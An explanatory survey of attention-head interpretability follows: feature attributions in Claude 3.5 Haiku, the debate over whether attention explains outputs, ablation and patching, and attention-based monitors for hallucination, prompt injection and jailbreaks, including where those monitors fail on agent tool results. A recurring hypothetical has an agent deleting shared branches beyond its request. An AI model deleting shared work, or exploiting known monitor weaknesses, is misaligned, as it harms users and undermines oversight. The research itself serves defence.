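The method relies on features, which are directions in a model's vectors that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A separately trained network, often a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each token's vector as a sum of a few active features plus an error term. Anthropic's internal version of HeadVis uses a dictionary of ten million features.

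Before softmax, a head's score for two tokens is xᵀWy, apart from scaling, where x is the current token's vector, y is the other token's vector, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ and y = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂, where each f and g is a feature and each a and b is its strength. The score is then the sum of four terms of the form aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀWgⱼ), one for each pair of features. A real dictionary of features gives many more terms, including some for its reconstruction errors, and the engineer reads them in order of size.

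Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which it completed with "Sue". They found two independent matches between the final "Mary" and the earlier "Sue". A feature for "Mary" matched a feature for "token after 'Mary'", and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle matched the same kind of feature at the other position. With invented numbers, the contributions could look like this:

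| Feature at the final "Mary" | Feature at "Sue": token after "Mary" | Feature at "Sue": name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The two matches account for 5.0 of the total score of 5.3, but the attention map would show only one large weight. A parallel method, OV attribution, relates features at the attended token to the features that the head writes at the current token.

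Attributions are only calculations, so Kamath and colleagues checked several by intervening in the model. In a similar text about "Aunt Sally", they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally", but only where certain heads computed their scores. Haiku then stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. In another experiment, Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

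QK attribution explains the score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the competing tokens' scores. An engineer would have to inspect those scores by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* proposes another way to split the query-key space into readable components, but that method is also meant to explain high scores.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

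Luger and colleagues present four cases, which range from a head they could explain easily to one they only partly understand.

The easy case was an induction head in the middle layers that works on sounds. In a poem, both tokens of "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not occurred before. QK attribution showed that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's output then promoted a line break, as an ordinary induction head copies the token it attends to. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, or relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle". The induction score counts only exact repetitions, so a search by score alone could miss such heads.

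Another head was already known to help Haiku measure the width of a line of text. Its patterns across the dataset showed three unrelated behaviours. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which is the known behaviour. It also connects the parts of long words that the tokeniser has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year. For example, the tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs.

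The tokeniser splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and nothing in the attributions suggested an exception. But when Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Someone who had looked at 1776 and a few similar examples would have predicted the wrong result for 1990.

The researchers noticed the third head because it helped Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question, and its token patterns gave only a vague idea of its role. The PCA plots showed one continuous cloud. Feature attributions were more informative, and suggested that the head finds content the model has marked as relevant and copies it forward, whether the text is a quiz, a sentiment-classification function or a dialogue between two speakers. In support of this, the head's key matrix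 brought together several features whose vectors in the model were almost unrelated, as if they were interchangeable for the head. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced.

The last head seemed to pick out the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in the same country when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. A head with no preference would have done so in about 20%. Consistent with this, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and was nearly orthogonal to those of foreign cities, at 0.01.

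On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear, and some of the head's strongest examples didn't involve places. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution traced this to a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a". So the later head was responding at least partly to information from an earlier word rather than to "a" itself.

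To test this explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The weight was 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Zambia suppressed the attention, as the hypothesis predicts. But a typical country other than Zambia also reduced the weight by 0.60, so most of the original 0.87 must depend on something more specific to Ivory Coast than being foreign to the text.

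### What this means for debugging one odd output

Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The line-width head also had unrelated behaviours, and the answer-selection head had a broader version of its known behaviour. They base "rarely" on earlier studies and a few heads they chose because they found them interesting, not on a measured frequency. Even so, these cases show that a label based on a single task is unreliable.

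An engineer investigating one unexpected action starts with a single text. Consider an agent that deleted branches on a shared server after a request to "clean up old branches". Suppose a head gave "old" a weight of 0.8 when the model wrote the delete command. The engineer might conclude that the head made the model treat the shared branches as old. But if the same head links adjectives to later commands in thousands of harmless transcripts, the weight is normal and does not distinguish this run from the harmless ones.

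The four cases suggest a more careful procedure. The engineer can look at the head across a dataset, then change one detail of the original text at a time, as in the country swap. The sweep over years shows why it helps to try many variants. The engineer can also change the head itself and check whether the model still writes the delete command, which would test whether the head affects the action.

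Even switching a head off is an imperfect test when the head has several roles. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), this disrupts unrelated functions at the same time. The result can therefore show that the head matters without showing what it does. In Haiku, disabling the line-width head to correct a formatting error could also affect how the model handles years and long words.

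### Searching for patterns automatically

The tools described so far rely on a person to recognise a pattern. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), Katzy, Popescu and colleagues trained a vision model, AP-MAE, to do this for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code. AP-MAE treats an attention map as a 256-by-256-pixel greyscale image, divides it into patches, hides half of them and learns to reconstruct the hidden half. Katzy and colleagues used 72 million maps from Java code, and training took less than 100 hours of computing time on A100 graphics processors. They put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale because a few tokens with very high attention otherwise prevented the model from learning the rest of the pattern.

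A trained AP-MAE can summarise any attention map as 512 numbers, and clustering these summaries groups similar patterns for each head. Some clusters contained familiar shapes, such as the diagonal bands of induction heads and vertical stripes on individual tokens. Others contained nested squares that the researchers had not found in earlier work. The squares disappeared when the researchers fed the model random tokens, which suggests that the squares reflect meaningful processing.

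Katzy and colleagues then tested whether the patterns could be used to predict if StarCoder2's next token was correct. For each prediction, they gave a classifier only the cluster that each head's map belonged to, and not the correct token. Half the predictions were correct, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55% to 60% of the time when the missing code was an identifier, a Boolean value or a text string, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model. The patterns therefore carry some information about correctness, but too little to make a useful alarm on their own.

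The classifier also identified the heads most associated with right and wrong predictions. Switching off a few of them improved StarCoder2's accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made every originally correct prediction wrong. For line endings in the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after the researchers switched off 200 or 400 heads, depending on which group they chose.

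The largest improvement was a net gain of 271 correct predictions on a test set of 2,000, half of which the model had originally got wrong. A model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose, so the same intervention might help much less in normal use. The method is better suited to narrowing hundreds of heads down to a few that deserve closer study, which is how Katzy and colleagues recommend using it. They note that it locates patterns but does not explain them.

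### What remains difficult

Long texts are the most immediate problem for anyone monitoring agents. AP-MAE worked with exactly 256 tokens and BertViz is for short inputs, but an agent's transcript can be far longer. SAVIS makes a long text easier to display but must still obtain the token-level weights first. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have studied long-distance attention heads less than other heads. They want to know, for instance, how a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) still guides a model many turns later. The same question arises when an agent ignores a restriction it received hours earlier.

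When a head has several roles, researchers need a unit of analysis smaller than the head. One proposal is to replace the head with several simpler heads, each responsible for one behaviour, and to check that together they reproduce the original output. Luger and colleagues suggest the line-width head as a test case but have not yet split it. Existing methods break an attention layer's output into single directions. These methods can separate unrelated behaviours, but they also tend to divide one complex behaviour, such as copying, into many pieces.

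It is also unclear whether the problem grows with model size. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* argues that heads in larger models appear to have more roles. In StarCoder2, heads in the 7-billion-parameter model produced a wider variety of patterns than those in the 3-billion-parameter model, but the 15-billion-parameter model had fewer highly varied heads than the 7-billion-parameter model. The variety of a head's patterns is also only a rough indication of the variety of its roles.

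A behaviour can also involve several heads. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of Haiku's heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that without the freezing, later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. An engineer who switches off one head and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the head played no part in the behaviour.

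Some behaviours may be harder to detect because no individual head reveals them. Each head would contribute a small part that looks like noise or like something else. Luger and colleagues suspect this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Such a behaviour would be hard to find with current tools, because users start by choosing a single head.

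## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

The explanation that an agent deleted shared branches because an attention head attended to the word "old" may be false, even though it is easy to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge will rely on it.

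Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness on the model itself. In 2019 three groups ran such tests on attention weights and reached different conclusions, partly because they were considering different kinds of explanation.

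### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

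Their main model was much simpler than a current language model. A recurrent network read the text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model made its prediction from that average.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which estimate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word, and with the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on posts about hockey and baseball to 0.47 on hospital records. For deletion, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. A likely reason is that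 the recurrent network had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each vector, so a weight no longer applied to just one word.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. They found other weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same 1%. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically moved this prediction by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they often found weights that were almost as different from the originals as their measure allowed but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. Records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. They suspect that a few words in these records were strong evidence, so moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

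### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that the attention layer receives, whatever those vectors represent. Their models sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, choosing among five or ten categories.

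"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first tested whether a model chose a different category when its largest attention weight was set to zero and the others were rescaled to add up to 1. For comparison, it repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight. In the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the test documents. When only one removal changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the largest weight.

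Serrano and Smith then ranked the weights in different ways and removed them from the top of each ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention often did better than a random order, but ranking by gradients was usually better still. In each of the 16 models whose vectors included context, gradients needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without context, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results with their simpler network.

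Jacovi and Goldberg point out a weakness in removal tests, which assume that each part of the input contributes independently. If two sentences both identify a question as about sport, removing either one may leave the output unchanged, even though the model used both. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that such repetition probably explains some of the unchanged decisions, but it doesn't explain why gradients identified smaller decisive sets than attention did in the same documents.

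### What the alternative weights prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations Jain and Wallace found but objected to their argument from alternative weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights as part of its overall training, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. The IMDB reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

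"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests, using the same kind of recurrent model as "Attention is not Explanation". One test trained a model with equal weights on every token. On news articles, this reduced the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The learned attention weights contributed little on that task, so changing them could not reveal much. On the diabetes records, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

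Another test measured how much attention weights vary between models that differ only in their random starting values. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), eight such models had similar weights. On records without diabetes, their weights differed widely, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found on those records are less striking.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to match the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. The last test gave the weights from both kinds of model to a simple classifier that examined each word without its context. The F1 scores were:

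| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier more than the alternatives did on three of the four datasets, so learned attention contains information about which words matter for the task. But a word can help predict the right answer even if the original model did not rely on it in a particular text, so this test does not show that the weights faithfully explain the model's output.

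Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the kind of explanation a reader wants. Their results leave room for attention as a plausible account, but they caution against treating it as the one faithful account. An engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a branch needs a faithful account, and for that purpose "Attention is not Explanation" and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", disagree less than their titles suggest. People can also deliberately make a model's attention misleading.

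### When many weights give the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) approach the problem mathematically in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if only one set of weights could have produced the head's output. In a long text, the weights are generally not identifiable.

Suppose each of a head's value vectors contains one number, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 2. The rest of the model receives the same number in both cases, so the model's final output is the same.

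Real value vectors are longer, but different weights can still produce the same output once there are enough tokens. With n tokens, a row of the map has n weights. If each value vector has d numbers, matching the head's output imposes at most d conditions on the weights, and making them add up to 1 imposes one more. At least n − d − 1 degrees of freedom remain. In the base version of BERT, d is 64, so the weights are not identifiable for texts of 66 tokens or more. In a model that hides later tokens, n is the number of tokens the current one can attend to. An agent's transcript passes this limit almost immediately. The alternative weights may still be very close to the original ones if nearly all of a row's weight is on one token.

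Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. The remainder, which they call effective attention, can include negative numbers and need not add up to 1. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak of attention on the separator token, which fits the later finding that this token's value vectors tend to be short. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that keeps the weights non-negative and adding up to 1.

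Brunner and colleagues showed that other weights would have had the same effect, but not that the model could have computed them. The head does compute one particular set of weights, and an engineer can read them directly. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the weights come from queries and keys, so the dimension of the key vectors also limits which weights are possible. As with Jain and Wallace's alternatives, the importance of Brunner and colleagues' result depends largely on whether to count weights that the model would never produce.

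### Evidence from large language models

The three 2019 studies that began the dispute used small classifiers with one or two attention layers, and Brunner and colleagues used BERT. Current language models have far more heads and choose among many thousands of tokens. Serrano and Smith warned that almost any change might alter the output of such models, so checking whether the output changes would be too crude a test.

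*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a test on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that removes sentences from the prompt, starting with those an explanation ranks highest, and measures the probability of the original output after each removal. The faster this probability falls, the more faithful the ranking. An engineer could test a ranking from attention weights in the same way.

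Attention sometimes differs between right and wrong answers. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), researchers asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was false. All ten gave the false claim a larger average share of attention just before a wrong answer than just before a right one. The difference was statistically significant in nine models, even after allowing for the length of the claim. The researchers did not alter the attention, so the extra attention may have accompanied the errors without causing them.

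In another task, attention was nearly the same whether the model succeeded or failed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to avoid a particular word. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, the instruction's mention of it received 1.1% of attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These figures are averages over attention heads, so they could hide a difference in a few specialised heads.

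In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before softmax, in every head of models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model. They seemed to get worse in the larger LLaMA model, and gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out.

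Yet when Dangal and Shakya added commas to the text at clause boundaries, predictions 40 to 80 tokens away suffered less. They conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive. The evidence is limited because they ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds and confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although the behavioural tests covered much longer distances. We can also learn little about a single head from pushing every head in the same direction. When Kamath and colleagues altered the inputs to selected heads' scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its answer about the banana changed.

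Jacovi and Goldberg expected faithfulness to vary, and they recommended measuring its degree for each model, task and type of input. It varied between datasets in a system for detecting fake speech, which is not a language model. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared the system's attention with the effect of interventions on its decisions. The correlation was 0.62 on one dataset and −0.28 on another, where it was not statistically significant. The attention maps were equally stable on both datasets, so their stability did not indicate how faithful they were.

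### Switching a head off

An engineer can test whether attention weights explain a particular output by intervening in the model. In ablation, the engineer switches off an attention head, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures how the model's output changes.

Ablating an attention head is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined existing code that set part of the attention block's output to zero. The output projection has already mixed the heads together by that stage, so the code removed a bit of every head instead of all of one. Huang compared it with a correct ablation of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a repeated sequence of four words. The two methods' results had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

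The choice of measure matters too. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the sequences correctly, so a head could make the model much less confident without changing many answers. On an arithmetic task, the model got every answer wrong, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which can show a change in both cases.

An engineer also needs to know what switching off an arbitrary head would do. Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the sequences and tested them on the other half. Switching off one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which corresponds to cutting the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also compares selected heads with random ones, switching off up to half of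 the heads in a model.

Switching off the five heads gave strong evidence that they affected the word-sequence task, but not that they were specialised for it, because arithmetic also suffered. The extra harm to word sequences was not clearly greater than for random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the extra harm was clearly greater for the selected heads than for random ones. Huang adds that a head's output is never exactly zero in normal use, so part of any effect may come from putting the model in an unfamiliar state. Replacing the output with its average over many texts could help check this, but Huang did not try it.

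A small effect is also hard to interpret. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports that switching off the six heads that seemed most influential lowered a classifier's F1 score by only 0.007 to 0.015. Other heads may have compensated, as in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

Ablation removes everything a head does, so it cannot show whether the attention weights themselves were important. Their role can be tested by making them uniform and leaving the rest of the head intact. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports this test on Geneformer, a transformer for gene-expression data. Making the weights uniform in the five or ten heads that best recovered known gene relationships had no measurable effect on predictions about disturbed genes. The ROC-AUC was 70.4% with five altered heads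 and 70.3% with ten.

### Swapping in a head's output

Activation patching replaces an attention head's output on one text with the output it produced on another. For example, "The report about the Impressionists" should continue with "has", and "The reports about the Impressionists" with "have". An engineer runs the model on the plural text and stores one head's output at "Impressionists", then runs the model on the singular text, inserts the stored output at the same position, and lets the model finish its computation.

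A convenient measure is the log-probability of "has" minus that of "have". Suppose it is 2 for the singular text, −2 for the plural text, and 1 after the swap. The swap moved the result by 1, and the two texts differ by 4, so this head's output accounts for a quarter of the difference. If swapping another head's output leaves the result at 2, there is no sign that it carried the information, although a later head may have compensated.

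The choice of texts determines what the test can reveal. Because these two differ only in whether "report" is singular or plural, a change in the output suggests that the head carries information about number. If the second text were about a different subject, the engineer would learn that the head mattered but not why. To investigate the deleted branches, the engineer could compare "clean up old branches" with "clean up my branches". Patching also avoids setting outputs to zero, although a head's output from one text and everything else from another may still be an unusual combination.

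The test can reveal a cause that the attention map doesn't show. A head might give "report" and "reports" the same weight but pass on different value vectors. Its maps for the two texts would then be identical, but swapping its output would change the verb. Swapping the weights and the values separately would show which one caused the change.

### Whether maps help people find faults

A map could be unfaithful and still help an engineer notice a problem, so the benefits Seo and colleagues measured don't show whether their displays were faithful.

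Jacovi and Goldberg explain why users making better decisions with a display is not evidence that the display faithfully shows how the model works. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

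Another risk is that people accept whatever a display suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts tended to trust explanations too much, though that finding concerns explanation tools in general, not attention maps specifically. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching to test language models' written explanations, not attention maps. The more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful, but the sample was small, and another language model judged their plausibility.

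An engineer who already suspects that "old" caused the deletion can probably find a head that attends to it, since there are hundreds. To test whether maps reveal faults that people don't already suspect, researchers could give a model a fault with a known cause and compare how often people with and without attention maps identify that cause without being told. Including some models without the fault would show how often the maps lead people to a cause that isn't there.

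## Attention patterns as an automatic warning signal

An attention map can be useful as an alarm even if it doesn't explain the output. If certain attention patterns usually accompany mistakes, a program can check for those patterns, whether or not the attention caused the mistakes. A program can also process far more weights than a person could look at.

An attention-based alarm works in four steps. Software extracts the attention weights as the model runs and condenses them into features, such as one number per head. A classifier then combines the features into a score. Many researchers use logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Finally, an engineer uses labelled examples to set the alarm threshold. Most studies skip this last step and report only the ROC-AUC.

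### Unsupported statements

A model that summarises a document sometimes adds claims the document doesn't support, which researchers call contextual hallucinations. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that this happens more often when a model attends to its own recent output instead of the document. For each head, at each step, they calculated a lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

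C is the average attention weight on a token of the prompt, and N is the average weight on a token the model has generated so far. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a prompt of 100 tokens and 40% to the 20 tokens of its answer so far. Then C is 0.006, N is 0.02 and the ratio C/(C + N) is 0.23. Averaging keeps a long prompt from dominating the ratio. However, the first token belongs to the prompt, so an attention sink there can raise C even if the head gives the document little attention.

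Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so every step yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each ratio over a passage and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the passage was supported. They used the model's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of these answers and summaries. In a check of 70 summaries, human judgments matched GPT-4o's 97% of the time.

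A classifier trained on question answering reached a ROC-AUC of 91.2% on new answers and 85.3% on summaries when passages were marked out in advance. In live monitoring, there are no markings to show where an unsupported passage begins, so the researchers also trained a version that classified eight tokens at a time. Its ROC-AUC was 87.1% on question answering but only 66.1% on summaries.

The learned coefficients only partly fit the original idea, because more attention to the prompt went with supported statements in some heads and with unsupported ones in others. Removing either group of heads made the classifier worse. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that some heads tie the text to the document while others keep it consistent with what the model has already written. The signal was also spread across many heads, and using only the ten with the largest coefficients lowered the ROC-AUC on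 summaries from 85.3% to 71.2%.

The researchers also used the classifier to steer the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated eight candidates for each eight-token chunk of text, and the software kept the one the classifier scored best. On another set of 1,000 news articles, the number of incorrect summaries fell from 510 to 414. The extra candidates made generation slower.

### Injected instructions

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, used attention to detect prompt injection. They found that at the last token of the input, certain heads normally attend to the original instruction but shift towards an injected one during an attack. To measure this, they added up the weights that the last token gives to the original instruction:

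Attn(I) = Σ αᵢ, summed over every token i in the instruction I

The focus score is the average of Attn(I) over a few selected heads, and a low focus score triggers the alarm.

To select the heads, Hung and colleagues ran the model on 30 generated sentences, with and without an injected instruction. They kept a head only if its normal average minus four standard deviations was higher than its average under attack plus four standard deviations. For example, a head with a normal average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.03 has a lower limit of 0.48. If its average under attack is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the upper limit is 0.40, so the head qualifies. In Llama 3 8B, only 0.3% of heads passed, or about three out of 1,024.

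On deepset, a public collection of short prompts, the focus score reached a ROC-AUC of 97% to 99% in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On another benchmark it reached 99% to 100%. Averaging over every head in Llama 3, instead of only the selected ones, lowered the result on deepset from 98.6% to 82.1%. Hung and colleagues concluded that the selected heads would work on other datasets without retraining.

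That conclusion did not hold for agents. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested the same five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data. Following Attention Tracker's published code, they divided the attention on the instruction by the total attention on both. They also fixed a bug that had misplaced the boundary between the instruction and the data in some models.

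Kawasaki and Lee compared Attention Tracker with their own method, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each its own coefficient. The coefficient is the head's average focus under attack minus its normal average, divided by the sum of the two variances (apart from a small correction). The table shows the average ROC-AUC over the five models. "Generated sentences" means that the researchers used only the original artificial training data, and "same benchmark" means that they trained on other examples from the benchmark they were testing:

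| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, generated sentences | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, generated sentences | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 97% | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 89% | 93% | 84% | 89% |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 72% | 95% | 83% | 94% |
| AgentDojo (multi-step agent tasks) | 57% | 62% | 62% | 94% |

Attention Tracker performed close to chance on AgentDojo, and choosing new attention heads barely helped. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to the long, structured tool results. In Llama 3, the focus scores of harmless and attacked runs largely overlapped. The selection rule also discards useful information, because it keeps only heads that attend less to the instruction during an attack. In Qwen2 1.5B on AgentDojo, 42% of heads attended more to the instruction during an attack.

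AttnDA's 94% score on AgentDojo is encouraging but uncertain. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo examples for both training and testing, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 84% to 100% even before accounting for the small training set. When they trained AttnDA on any one of the other three benchmarks, it scored only 62% to 65% on AgentDojo. An engineer would therefore need to train it on labelled attacks from an environment similar to the agent's own.

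### Attention entropy

Attention entropy, the measure of how evenly a head spreads its weight, doesn't require dividing the text into instruction and data. For n tokens with weights p₁ to pₙ, the normalised entropy is:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The normalised entropy of the attention weights is 0 if one token has all the weight and 1 if every token has the same weight. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as in the earlier example of "The invoice is", give a value of about 0.75.

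In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use entropy to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with requests it should refuse. They warn that raw entropy is an unreliable sign of danger, since some harmless prompts spread attention widely and some malicious ones concentrate it. *TERM* therefore compares the entropy during generation with a baseline from the end of the same prompt. It averages over all heads in one layer and includes only a limited number of recent tokens. In a long text, this limit excludes a sink on the first token, which would otherwise lower the entropy.

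A brief rise in entropy may mean nothing, so Dang and colleagues accumulate the signal over time. They convert the rise above the baseline, minus a small margin, into an activation η between 0 and 1, and update a running value C at each token:

C = ρ × (previous C) + (1 − ρ) × η

If ρ is 0.9, one activation close to 1 raises C from 0 to only about 0.1, but ten in a row raise it to about 0.65. As C rises, the software scales down what the monitored layer adds to the most recent tokens' vectors and can reverse the addition.

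Across seven kinds of jailbreak, this defence had an average success rate of at least 97% in two of its three main test models. That figure measures the intervention and the signal together, so it doesn't show how well entropy would work as an alarm. Dang and colleagues describe C as a way to control the intervention, not to label text as harmful, because harmless text can also produce long rises.

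### Learning from the whole map

The lookback ratio and the focus score each reduce a row of the attention map to one number per head. CHARM, which Frasca and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps more of the map by treating it as a graph. Each token is a node, and each attention weight belongs to an edge between two tokens. A graph neural network repeatedly updates the numbers at each node using the numbers at connected nodes, and learns which patterns of connections accompany errors.

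Such a classifier normally works only for the model that supplied its training data, because the head in the same position in another model usually behaves differently. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models wrote that a restaurant was open from Monday to Sunday, although their source listed it as closed on Mondays. At the token "Sunday", the correlation between the two models' lookback ratios across all matching heads was 0.04, so a head's ratio in one model was almost useless for predicting the ratio of the head in the same position in the other. Across 104 such tokens, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

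The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the matching parts of the output projection, leaves the model's output unchanged. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed LEMON so that such a swap cannot change its score. The order of layers does matter to the model, but models differ in depth, so LEMON also avoids relying on absolute layer numbers.

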